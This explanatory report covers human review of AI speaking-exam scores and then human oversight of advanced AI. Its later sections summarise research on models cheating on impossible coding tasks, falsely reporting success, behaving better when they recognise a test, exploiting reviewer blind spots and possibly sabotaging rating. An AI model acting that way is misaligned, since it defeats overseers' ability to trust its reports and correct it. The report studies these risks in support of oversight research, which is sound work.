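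A display is more useful when the AI has found something the reviewer can check. For a suspected memorised speech, the board could show the matching passage beside the transcript, without a probability or a proposed score. For an unclear recording, it could mark the moments where the speech-recognition software had low confidence in the words, so the reviewer can listen again. Nobody appears to have tested these displays on speaking examiners. Evidence can also create correlated errors, because it directs reviewers to what the AI flagged. The board should therefore record the reviewer's score before the evidence appears and again afterwards.

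If the board also wants to show the AI's verdict, it can do so last and record a third score from the reviewer. It can then use recordings that a panel has scored to check whether each step brings reviewers' scores closer to the panel's average. It should repeat the check as reviewers gain experience and whenever the AI changes, and stop showing anything that no longer helps.

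## Monitoring reviewers and testing whether their changes help

Exam boards check raters' accuracy before they start and while they work. A board can apply the same checks to people who review an AI's scores, but a reviewer can pass them all and still make those scores less accurate. To find out whether the reviewers' changes help, the board needs a separate test in which fresh raters score some of the same recordings.

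### Checks before and during scoring

New TOEFL raters train online and then must pass a certification test, according to Manna and colleagues. At the start of every session, they take a calibration test on the type of task they are about to score. Scoring leaders monitor them in real time and are supervised the same way when they work as raters on other shifts. Linguaskill examiners certify once a year, according to Cambridge English. They study marked responses with commentaries, practise on unmarked ones, and then must award marks within a set tolerance.

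These tests catch raters who have misunderstood the rubric, but a short test can't reliably detect moderate severity. If a rater's random errors have a standard deviation of 0.6 bands, the average over ten recordings has a standard error of 0.19. A rater who is 0.2 bands too severe will often look no different from one who isn't too severe.

Boards get more data on raters by mixing pre-scored responses into their ordinary work. Several experts agree on a score for each one beforehand, and the raters don't know which responses they are. ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021) describes two cases. In one, an experienced group of raters scored all year, about every 20th response was pre-scored, and each scoring leader supervised 12 raters. In the other, raters worked only during occasional trials of new questions, so the programme made every 10th response a pre-scored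 one and gave each leader six raters. Leaders can also rescore some of a rater's work, which is easier to arrange but compares the rater with one person instead of a consensus.

If reviewers normally see the AI's score, a pre-scored recording needs to show one too, or they will recognise it as a test. The board can attach a correct score to some of these recordings and a wrong score to others, then count how often reviewers reject correct scores and accept wrong ones.

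Cambridge English also checks Linguaskill examiners every month, using many-facet Rasch estimates of their severity and consistency, the distribution of their marks, and the time they spend on each part of the test. It holds a monthly meeting to decide what to do about any examiner flagged by these checks. Marking time is especially useful for monitoring reviewers, because someone who confirms the score of a two-minute answer after 20 seconds can't have listened to all of it at normal speed.

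Boards detect drift in a whole group of raters by having them rescore old responses. In the first ETS case, the programme did this every year with 2,000 responses from the previous three years. It investigated whenever responses originally given a particular score, such as a 2, now averaged more than 0.25 points higher or lower. Random error alone can trigger that rule at the ends of the scale, because some responses got a 5 partly by luck. If scores average 3 and a single rating has a reliability of 0.8, the original 5s should average about 4.6 the second time even without drift. Comparing the overall averages for a representative sample avoids this problem.

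### Separating drift from chance

A rater's average on pre-scored responses changes from week to week even if the rater's standards stay the same. A control chart, which factories have long used to monitor production, helps separate drift from this ordinary variation. It plots each new average against a centre line and upper and lower limits.

Suppose a reviewer independently scores 500 recordings a week, and every 20th already has a consensus score, which gives 25 comparisons. Over the past year the reviewer has averaged 0.1 bands below the consensus, and the differences on single recordings have a standard deviation of 0.6. The standard error of a weekly average is 0.6 ÷ √25, or 0.12. The usual limits are three standard errors either side of the centre line of −0.1, which gives −0.46 and 0.26.

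An average of −0.30 is within the limits and could easily be chance, while −0.50 is outside them and warrants an investigation. If the averages follow a normal distribution, chance alone puts a point outside the limits with a probability of 0.0027, according to *What are Control Charts?* in the engineering handbook of NIST, the US standards agency. That is about one week in 370 for each reviewer, so a board with 100 reviewers should expect a false alarm roughly every four weeks.

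Averages that stay inside the limits can still show drift. *Quality Control Charts in Large-Scale Assessment Programs* (Schafer, Coverdale and colleagues, 2011) lists six common warning signs, including seven points in a row on the same side of the centre line. For example, the reviewer's next eight weekly averages might be 0.02, −0.21, −0.18, −0.30, −0.15, −0.26, −0.24 and −0.19. All are inside the limits, but the last seven are below the centre line of −0.1. Without drift, the chance of seven given weeks all falling on the same side is 1 in 64, and these seven average −0.22, so the reviewer has probably become about 0.12 bands more severe.

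The chart is slow to detect small changes. If this reviewer became 0.2 bands more severe, it would take about 11 weeks on average for a point to cross the lower limit. If every 10th recording were pre-scored, it would take about four weeks. Also, because the centre line is the reviewer's own past average, a reviewer who has always been half a band too severe will produce a normal chart.

Control charts can be inexpensive. Schafer and colleagues describe how Maryland used them to monitor its school tests, including differences between one year's raters and the next, on a budget of less than $20,000. The state's expert advisers saw only the charts with unusual results.

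Boards that use both people and AI need to monitor both. Wang, Zechner and Sun (2018), in *Monitoring the performance of human and automated scores for spoken responses*, call for rigorous monitoring procedures and for comparing human and AI scores by question and by candidate subgroup. A chart of the average gap between AI and human scores is a good start, but it doesn't show why the gap changed. The humans may have drifted, the developer may have updated the AI, or different candidates may be taking the exam. If both the humans and the AI still score the pre-scored recordings as they did before, the board should check whether the candidates have changed. A new group may have an accent that the AI handles badly.

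### The blind re-scoring test

All these checks compare reviewers with expert scores or with their own past performance, but none compares the final scores with those the AI would have given alone. That comparison has to use real cases, because boards tend to choose pre-scored responses on which experts agree. Loukina and colleagues found that an AI scorer looks much more accurate on such responses than on ordinary ones, and the same may be true of reviewers.

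The board can make the comparison as follows:

1. Store the AI's score, A, and the final score after review, F, for every case.
2. Draw a random sample of reviewed cases.
3. Have fresh raters, who see neither score and had no part in the review, score each recording. Call their score P.
4. Calculate (A − P)² − (F − P)² for each case and average the results.

A positive average means that review brought scores closer to the true score, and a negative one means that it moved them away.

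Five fresh raters give the answer that the AI scored 3 and the reviewer changed to 4 scores of 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4, so P, their mean, is 3.4. The result is (3 − 3.4)² − (4 − 3.4)² = 0.16 − 0.36 = −0.20, so this change counts against review.

The board would get the same answer on average with only one fresh rater per case. A rater who gives 3 produces a result of −1 and one who gives 4 produces +1, so three of the first and two of the second again average −0.20. A single rater can easily get the sign wrong on one case, but these errors cancel over many cases.

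### Why the raters' noise cancels

Write P = T + e, where T is the true score and e is the fresh rater's error. Then

(A − P)² = (A − T)² − 2e(A − T) + e²

(F − P)² = (F − T)² − 2e(F − T) + e²

Subtracting the second line from the first removes e² and leaves

(A − P)² − (F − P)² = (A − T)² − (F − T)² + 2e(F − A)

The first two terms on the right are the real gain from review. If the fresh raters' errors average zero and are independent of A and F, the last term averages zero. The test therefore doesn't require an estimate of rater error, unlike PRMSE.

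Economists have the same problem when they compare forecasts of something nobody can measure exactly. Patton (2007), in *Volatility Forecast Comparison Using Imperfect Volatility Proxies*, showed that squared error still ranks two forecasts correctly when an unbiased but noisy measurement replaces the true value. But the noise inflates each forecast's measured error, so a board shouldn't report the average of (F − P)² as the error of its final scores. Hoga and Dimitriadis (2021), in *On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error*, proved that the noise also leaves the expected size of the difference between the two forecasts' errors unchanged, for squared error and a family of related measures.

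Absolute error is not in that family and can favour the worse score. Suppose 60% of raters would give an answer 3 and 40% would give it 4, so its true score is 3.4. The AI gives 3, and a review process that averages several judgments gives exactly 3.4. Measured against single fresh raters, the average absolute error is 0.40 for the AI's score and 0.48 for the reviewed score. The average squared error is 0.40 for the AI's score and 0.24 for the reviewed score, and the difference of 0.16 is the real reduction in squared error against the true score.

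The cancellation fails if the fresh raters' errors depend on A or F. Suppose the true score in the opening case were 3.8, so the change from 3 to 4 was good and the result should average 0.60. If the fresh rater sees the AI's 3 and moves halfway towards it, P averages 3.4 and the result averages −0.20, which makes a good change look harmful. Using the reviewer's own score as P biases the result in favour of changes. When that score has replaced the AI's, F always equals P, so every change counts as an improvement.

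### How many cases to rescore

The result for each case can also be written as

2 × (F − A) × (P − the midpoint between A and F)

Review has no effect on accuracy when the reviewer leaves the AI's score unchanged, so the board can concentrate on changed scores. To estimate the average effect across all reviewed scores, it should sample the changed ones at random and multiply their average effect by the share of reviewed scores that changed. It should also include some unchanged scores so that the fresh raters can't assume every recording is disputed.

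If reviewers change 20% of scores, always by one band, and the average gain is 0.15 per changed score, the gain is 0.03 per reviewed score. The example also assumes that true scores lie around the midpoints with a standard deviation of 0.4 and that a fresh rater's errors have a standard deviation of 0.6.

| Changed scores rescored | Fresh raters for each | Standard error per changed score |
|---|---|---|
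| 100 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.10 |
| 500 | 1 | 0.06 |

With 100 ratings, a result of 0.15 could easily be chance. Hoga and Dimitriadis show that a more precise reference makes it easier to tell two forecasts apart, and using five raters per recording reduces the standard error. However, spreading the same 500 ratings over 500 different recordings reduces it more. Using several raters per recording makes sense when the board has no more recordings with changed scores to add.

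The average can be positive even when many changes are harmful. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 answers. They correctly change five memorised speeches from 4 to 0, which contributes about 16 each, or 80 in total. They also change 200 other scores by one band, and these changes contribute an average of −0.3 each, or −60 in total. Review passes the test with an average of 0.02 per answer, but the average would have been 0.08 if the reviewers had changed only the memorised speeches. The board should calculate the result separately for each kind of change.

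### When fresh raters share a bias

Suppose the fresh raters' errors average b instead of zero. The last term in the derivation no longer disappears, and the test result is off by

2b × average of (F − A)

If fresh raters score candidates with a particular accent 0.2 bands too low, and reviewers lowered those candidates' scores by an average of 0.5 bands, the test overstates the benefit of review by 2 × (−0.2) × (−0.5), or 0.20. Reviewers look more accurate than they are because they share the fresh raters' bias.

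If all qualified raters share a bias, that bias is part of the true score. The formula therefore matters only when the fresh raters differ from the wider pool of raters, or when the board's standard comes from outside that pool, such as intelligibility to ordinary listeners.

When b is the same for all candidates, the error is small if reviewers raise scores about as much as they lower them. This does not hold when the bias affects only one group. For example, reviewers might lower the scores of speakers with one accent and raise everyone else's, so that F − A averages zero overall but not within that group. The board should therefore run the calculation separately for each large group.

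It can also work out how much bias would overturn its conclusion. If the measured gain is 0.05 and reviewers lowered scores by 0.1 on average, the real gain is 0.05 + 0.2b, where b is the fresh raters' average bias in bands and is negative if they are too severe. Review therefore helped unless the fresh raters are more than 0.25 bands too severe. Comparing their scores with those of a broader panel, or with listeners' transcriptions, might show whether a bias that large is plausible.

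### Why the usual statistics are not enough

Many organisations judge review by how often reviewers override the AI. This rate gives some idea of how large F − A tends to be in the formula for a single case, but not of whether the true score is on the reviewer's side of the midpoint.

Confidence is no better as a guide, since it was unrelated to severity or consistency among the raters of the Finnish writing exam.

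Random error lowers agreement between reviewers, but reviewers can also agree on the wrong score. If every reviewer lowers a correct 4 to a 3, they agree perfectly, and each change raises the squared error from 0 to 1. ETS recommends tracking agreement, but warns that agreement can't confirm that raters are using the rubric as intended.

### Auditing decisions that are right or wrong

Some reviewers check decisions instead of scores, such as whether an AI was right to flag a speech as memorised. An organisation might estimate the AI's accuracy by having one person check each decision in a random sample. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, a paper from October 2026, show what goes wrong when that person makes mistakes. In their model,

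share marked right = s × accuracy + f × (1 − accuracy)

Here s is the share of the AI's right decisions that people mark as right, and f is the share of its wrong decisions that they mark as right. Suppose people mark 80% of the AI's decisions as right:

| Right decisions marked right (s) | Wrong decisions marked right (f) | AI's actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 85% | 10% | 93% |
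| 95% | 40% | 73% |

All three rows produce the same 80%, so checking more decisions won't show which is correct. Choi and colleagues conclude that with one noisy label per decision and unknown human reliability, accuracy generally can't be determined without further assumptions. The organisation needs repeated labels, or a set of cases that experts have settled, to estimate s and f.

The size of that set limits the precision of the whole audit. If the second row is correct, and the organisation estimates s from 100 decisions known to be right and f from 50 known to be wrong, then by the formula in the paper, auditing 1,000 further decisions gives a standard error of about 4.8 percentage points for the AI's accuracy. Auditing an unlimited number would reduce it only to 4.5, because the uncertainty in the estimates of the reviewers' s and f would remain.

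The blind re-scoring test has a related weakness with pass or fail decisions. The only error a rater can make on a candidate who should pass is to fail them, so errors can't average zero for every candidate as they can on a scale. Suppose reviewers change a group of fails to passes, and only 45% of these candidates deserve to pass. Lenient fresh raters who pass 95% of deserving candidates and 25% of undeserving ones will pass 56.5% of the group. Most of the changes will therefore look right, although 55% were wrong. If the decisions come from scores, the board should run the test on the scores. Otherwise, it needs to estimate the fresh raters' error rates and correct for them.

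Choi and colleagues also tested ways of choosing which outputs to check by simulating audits of GPT-5.5's responses to multiple-choice questions with known answers. They grouped the responses by the model's stated confidence. With 200 checks, the typical error in estimated accuracy was 4.6 percentage points when they checked the same number from each group, and 2.5 when they checked each group in proportion to its size. The stated confidence didn't have to be well calibrated because it was used only to form the groups.

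Replacing the human checkers with a second AI does not remove the need for human labels, because people still have to measure the second AI's error rates. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers, which made 56 pairs. On text questions, the second AI reduced the number of human labels needed in only six pairs, even under favourable assumptions. On questions with images, it did not reduce the number in any pair.

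## Human judgment as the standard for overseeing advanced AI

An exam board that doubts its raters can check them by collecting more ratings. Developers of general AI systems such as chatbots face a harder problem, because they use human judgments both to train and to test their systems, and they increasingly ask people to judge work those people could not have done themselves. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI on such tasks, but most still depend on a human judgment being right at some point.

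### Where human judgments serve as the answer key

Chatbots learn partly from preference labels. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same question and label the one they prefer. Developers train a reward model to predict these labels, then adjust the chatbot so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. No step checks the labels against the truth, so if people tend to prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the reward model learns that preference too.

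Developers also use human labels to evaluate finished systems. People mark outputs as accurate or inaccurate, safe or harmful, and the system's score is the share that pass. Often people label only a small sample, and researchers use those labels to check an AI judge that labels the rest.

In debate, a proposed form of scalable oversight, AI systems argue about an answer and a judge decides which is right. Task decomposition splits a question that is too big for anyone to judge into smaller ones that people can answer. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* describes the person in such schemes as an "oracle", a source of answers that can be queried but not inspected. Because the answers vary at random, the person must be asked enough times to average out the noise, but repeated questions don't correct systematic errors.

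### How far people agree about AI outputs

In *TaP* (2025), which presents a method for generating preference data, human annotators agreed on their preferences in nearly 80% of 300 samples. AI annotators agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, though this may only reflect shared habits.

An 80% agreement rate between two labellers can arise in two different situations. If every pair of answers is equally hard to compare, and each labeller picks the answer most people prefer with probability p, two labellers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.8 when p is about 0.89. A majority vote of three would then pick the preferred answer 96% of the time. If instead everyone agrees on 60% of the pairs and chooses at random on the rest, two labellers also agree 80% of the time, but voting does not help because people have no general preference on the other 40%.

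Disagreement seems to concentrate on hard cases. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) looked at how experts, other people and AI models categorise texts. Experts agreed with one another 93% of the time when the AI models agreed on a text, but only 60% of the time when the models disagreed. The texts were not AI outputs, but the result suggests that experts who are sent the cases on which AI models differ may often disagree with one another too.

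Raw agreement also depends on how common each label is. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts agreed on 92.6% of their annotations, but kappa was only 0.067. The experts labeled nearly all the items "correct". Two people who each gave that label to a random 96% of items would agree about 92% of the time, so the high agreement rate doesn't show that the experts would notice the same mistakes.

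Other studies report higher values. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated AI replies to people seeking emotional support. Kappa was 0.80 for how far a reply soothed the person and 0.69 (95% interval 0.39 to 0.85) for how far it reframed the problem. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), two experts labelled 100 responses by whether the AI had maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced its claim after a user disagreed. Kappa was 0.54, rising to 0.67 when the researchers merged "maintained" with "modified" and "abandoned" with "replaced", so much of the disagreement was about degree. The AI judge that labelled the full set agreed with a human expert about as well (0.52) as the two experts agreed with each other. As with exam scorers, this shows that the judge is similar to a person but doesn't establish that either is right.

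More labels won't always settle differences between experts. If half of a panel values blunt feedback and half values tact, the panel's average won't match any member's standard. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) treats disagreement among experts as something researchers need to understand, not just noise to remove from the data.

### The assumption that someone can judge each piece

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), examines an especially demanding use of human judgment. Under the plan it considers, AI agents would do more and more of the research on making AI safe. People and agents would then combine the results into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next AI system is not scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden goal. If the estimate is too optimistic, developers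 may release a dangerous system.

The paper separates "crisp" tasks, such as proving a theorem, from "fuzzy" ones that have no clear criteria. People judge some fuzzy tasks well, such as whether a picture contains a bus, but their judgment is systematically flawed on others, including many in safety research. For example, researchers can't safely put a powerful system in a position to do serious harm to see what happens, so they run substitute tests and then have to judge how much those tests reveal.

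Decomposition is supposed to make such judgments manageable. But according to Bowkis and colleagues, current protocols assume that a single human can judge each subtask clearly and correctly. One subtask might be to decide how relevant an experiment on a specially built model is to the system that developers want to release. Experts may disagree about that as much as about the original question. Bowkis and colleagues accept that decomposition is still useful if each subtask is easier to judge than the whole, but consider it an open question whether this is true in safety research.

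Even if each subtask is judged correctly, the overall conclusion can be wrong when errors are correlated across subtasks. Suppose ten studies each suggest that a system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If the errors are independent, the probability that all ten mislead is about one in ten million. If all ten rest on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and they all mislead when it is, the probability is at least 5%. Errors can be correlated because the agents share training data, the reviewers share biases or the studies share methods. The exam board has the same problem, except that it can estimate the correlation from rescored recordings.

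Bowkis and colleagues expect AI errors to be harder for reviewers to spot than human ones. For example, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested, a mistake a human researcher would be unlikely to make. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues similarly point out in *AI alignment is a human problem* that AI systems can solve expert-level problems and still fail in unintuitive ways. Agents also produce a lot of work quickly, which pressures reviewers to hurry.

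Most of this is argued rather than measured, but Bowkis and colleagues do cite developers' tests from 2026 in which models faced impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45% of cases, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29%. These results show that models produce misleading work, though Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many current errors are fairly easy to catch.

### People overseeing a model that is right three times in four

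*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested how people judge answers from a model that can usually answer better than they can. Both studies in the paper used two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that the model was right most of the time but not always. It was right on exactly 75% of the questions.

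In the first study, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each. They gave a first answer alone, talked to the chatbot model GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and then gave a final answer. Half of them first read arguments the model had written for both answers. The researchers also told half the participants about a £6 bonus they would earn if an AI became more accurate by imitating their questioning. Knowing about the bonus made no significant difference.

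People in the second study had more time and better sources. Over several weeks, 106 British freelancers worked through 48 questions each. For each question, they saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online without AI. Half also got a list of questions from the model that might help them check its answer. A separate group of ten did the research without seeing anything from the model.

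| Who answered | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 75% | 75% |
| People without the model | 55% | 73% |
| People with the model | 69% | 74% |
| People with the model and extra help | 73% | 73% |

In the first study, the two groups using the model averaged 71%, significantly below the 75% they would have reached by copying its original answers. They were right on 72 of the 192 questions the model had got wrong, but their overall accuracy implies that they were wrong on about 100 of the 576 it had got right. Not all of those 72 correct answers came from good scrutiny. In 20 of the conversations, the model itself supported the correct answer after first giving the wrong one. In 40, the participant drew contradictions out of the model, pieced the answer together from its replies, or did both.

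Reading arguments for both sides didn't significantly improve people's overall accuracy, but in an exploratory analysis it did make them more accurate where the model was wrong.

The model-written research questions in the second study didn't help. In the first wave of 67 participants, they reduced accuracy from 74% to 72%. The effect disappeared in the second wave, when Recchia and colleagues paid $15 for each correct answer and changed the instructions. The questions may have been poor, since experts thought only about 40% of them would steer a non-expert in a useful direction.

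Participants became more confident in the model's answer after doing their own research, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that fits what one already believes. Online sources that supported the same wrong answers could explain part of the rise.

Only ten people worked without the model, too few for firm conclusions, but their 73% accuracy suggests a missed opportunity to use independent judgments. If two such people judged each question independently, and the second settled disagreements between the first and the model, accuracy would be about 83% by the tie-break formula, assuming independent errors. It would be lower if people and the model tended to get the same questions wrong. Scores among the ten also varied widely, with two people at 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people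 who saw the model's answers, and two at 50% and 58%.

### The reanalysis of an earlier success

These results contradict an encouraging one from 2022, when Bowman and colleagues found that people talking to a language model answered questions better than either the people or the model alone. One set of questions tested factual knowledge, and the other tested comprehension of long stories that participants didn't have time to read in full. Bowman and colleagues suggested that cross-examining the model had helped.

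Recchia and colleagues went back to the transcripts and found that, on the factual questions, people who ended up with the right answer had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up wrong. In a replication with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Accuracy in the original data was highest when people sent no messages.

This suggests that people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. Suppose a person knows 30% of the answers and the model is right on 75% of the others. Together they score 82.5% (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.75), even if the person never detects an error in the model's reasoning. The gain over the model alone disappears once the model also correctly answers every question the person knows.

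The transcripts don't prove this explanation, because hard questions could lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. The explanation also doesn't account for the gain on the story questions, where the number of messages made no difference. But it does show that a person and an AI can do better together than either does alone, even if the person isn't any good at oversight.

Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges overseeing a modern frontier model did better with a scalable oversight protocol than by simply consulting the model. Their own studies used models from 2023 and very simple forms of help. In the published version of *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) caution that the null results provide little evidence about the promise of scalable oversight in general.

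### Where the comparison with exams breaks down

Random error averages out in much the same way in exam scoring and chatbot training, but a bias that reviewers share does more damage in chatbot training. An exam scorer that has learned to mark down an accent will probably keep marking it down by about the same amount. A chatbot's developers keep adjusting it towards whatever gets higher ratings, so it can learn to exploit a bias. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this pressure concentrates an AI's remaining errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

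Suppose 20% of an AI's answers contain an error. Reviewers catch half of these errors 90% of the time and the other half only 10% of the time, so they find errors in 10% of answers. If training removes each kind of error in proportion to how often reviewers catch it, the first kind falls from 10% of answers to 1%, and the second from 10% to 9%. The true error rate falls from 20% to 10%, but the rate reviewers find falls from 10% to 1.8%, so the AI seems to have improved far more than it has. Reviewers also now catch only 18% of the remaining errors, compared with 50% before.

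Exam candidates also exploit scoring, for example by memorising templates that sound fluent. But a candidate sees only a handful of scores, while AI training can use feedback on a huge number of answers.

The true score is another difference. A panel's average squared error is

shared bias² + error variance of one rater ÷ number of raters

If raters share a bias of 0.5 and each rater's random errors have a standard deviation of 0.6, the mean squared error is 0.61 for one rater and 0.29 for the average of ten, and it never falls below 0.25 however many raters are added. In an exam, the shared bias doesn't count as error because the true score includes any bias that qualified raters share. Letting a panel define the truth is reasonable for speech, which is meant for human listeners. It makes much less sense when reviewers must judge whether a system more capable than they are is safe. Their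 average opinion would show only what they believe, and there may be no better-qualified panel to ask. Tasks beyond human skill don't always have this problem, since software can check a formal proof without anyone judging whether it is convincing.

Exam boards can also hide the AI's score from a reviewer, but Recchia and colleagues point out that overseers of an advanced model may know or guess its answer anyway. Someone assessing whether a model is safe will usually know that its own answer is yes, and may trust that answer because the model is so often right about other things.

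An exam scorer treats a recording the same way whether or not the board will check it, so a random sample can reveal its error rate. An advanced model, however, might recognise a test and behave better than it would in use. A random sample of test outputs would then make its faults look rarer than they are. Bowkis and colleagues set deliberate sabotage aside and argue that review could still fail. A model that behaves better when tested would make that serious problem worse.

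Finally, exam boards can correct many mistakes after the fact, as Cambridge did when it found two years of wrong IELTS results. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research lacks a similarly safe way to learn from errors, because researchers might not discover that an assessment was wrong until after a dangerous system has been released.

### Debate with a weaker judge

One reply is that AI can make the judge's task easier. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested whether a critic helps a weak judge recognise wrong answers from a stronger model. A "proposer" model wrote a solution and argued for it, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge heard only the proposer. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles,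 all with answers software could check.

The judges were scored by macro-F1. F1 combines precision and recall for one verdict, and macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect". If 74% of solutions are right, a judge who approves everything is 74% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only about 0.43, because the judge never identifies a wrong solution.

The last two columns below show how often judges who reached the right verdict had worked through the problem themselves, according to a review of the transcripts.

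| Stronger model and judge | Task | Gain from debate (points of macro-F1) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
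| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

The larger Qwen pair gained only 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Where debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from approving wrong solutions. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. The critic's first statement provided all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing.

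The experiment used five pairs of models, so these conditions are only a plausible hypothesis. All the judges were AI models, so the experiment can't show how people would respond. Jain and colleagues gave human fact-checkers a short debate between AI outputs and found no significant difference in their accuracy. Elasky and colleagues also didn't train a model on the judges' verdicts or test any fuzzy tasks. They recommend checking beforehand that the critic outperforms the judge, but this requires cases with known answers, which are hardest to find where oversight matters most.

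### Specialists who can only rule answers out

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) addresses questions that no single expert can answer. A heart specialist who can't name a patient's disease may still be sure that it isn't a heart condition. In the paper's protocol, each multiple-choice question goes to a randomly chosen specialist who is responsible for one of the options and says only whether that option is right.

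If there are K options and the specialist correctly rules one out at random from the wrong ones, an AI that is right never picks the excluded option. An AI that is wrong picks it with probability 1 ÷ (K − 1). This means that

AI's accuracy = (K − 1) × share of excluded options avoided − (K − 2)

With four options, an AI that avoids the excluded one 90% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%, and this estimate can be made without knowing the right answers.

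Ruling out one option gives less information than naming the right one, so the method needs 1 + (K − 2) ÷ accuracy times as many labels to match the precision of ordinary labels, where K is the number of options. That is about four times as many in this example, but 71 times with 16 options and an AI that is right 20% of the time.

Yin and colleagues tested the method on questions about science, medicine, mathematics and finance. On three of four standard tests, estimates that combined the exclusions with a smaller number of ordinary labels were within one percentage point of the accuracy measured with all the answers. On the fourth and smallest test, the estimate was almost six points too high. They also used exclusions to guide an automated search for better ways of organising AI agents, and the resulting systems outperformed hand-made designs.

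No specialists took part, however. Yin and colleagues generated the exclusions from the answer keys, so every one was correct. If 5% of exclusions ruled out the right answer, an AI that is 95% accurate on four-option questions would avoid the excluded option 93.7% of the time, and the formula would put its accuracy at 81%. Collecting more labels would make this estimate more precise but wouldn't correct it. Yin and colleagues suggest extensions for noisy and biased labels, but these would need estimates of the specialists' error rates. The method also needs a list of possible answers, which an open-ended safety assessment doesn't provide.

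### DeepMind's reasons for keeping people involved

Jain and colleagues expect people to remain necessary even if AI becomes the better rater overall. One reason is that people and AI have different weaknesses, so a model that learns to exploit an AI rater's flaws during training may not be able to exploit a person in the same way. Their fact-checking experiment supports a modest version of this claim, since people improved on the AI where its confidence was low. But the AI assistance that had helped the workers stopped helping once they had more practice, and Jain and colleagues call the goal of combining human and AI strengths a "moving target".

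Another reason to use human judgment as the standard is that people decide what counts as good behaviour. Human values change, and Jain and colleagues doubt that an AI could work out what people want in completely new situations without asking them. On questions of preference, people are by definition more accurate than AI. Judging preferences is also the part of AI oversight most like a speaking exam, because a large, representative panel could provide something like a true score. But being the authority on preferences doesn't make people reliable judges of whether a computer program is secure. People could also give their input at a different stage, for example by writing the rules that AI raters apply or checking the raters' work.

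Their last reason is that a capable AI rater might sabotage the rating process, whereas societies have long experience of deciding which people to trust and guarding against those who abuse that trust. This argument would still apply if the AI scored higher than people on every available test, because an AI that behaved differently when tested could also earn those scores. The argument supports giving people the authority to refuse or withdraw trust. It doesn't show that they could recognise sabotage by a more capable system, which the fact-checking experiment didn't test.
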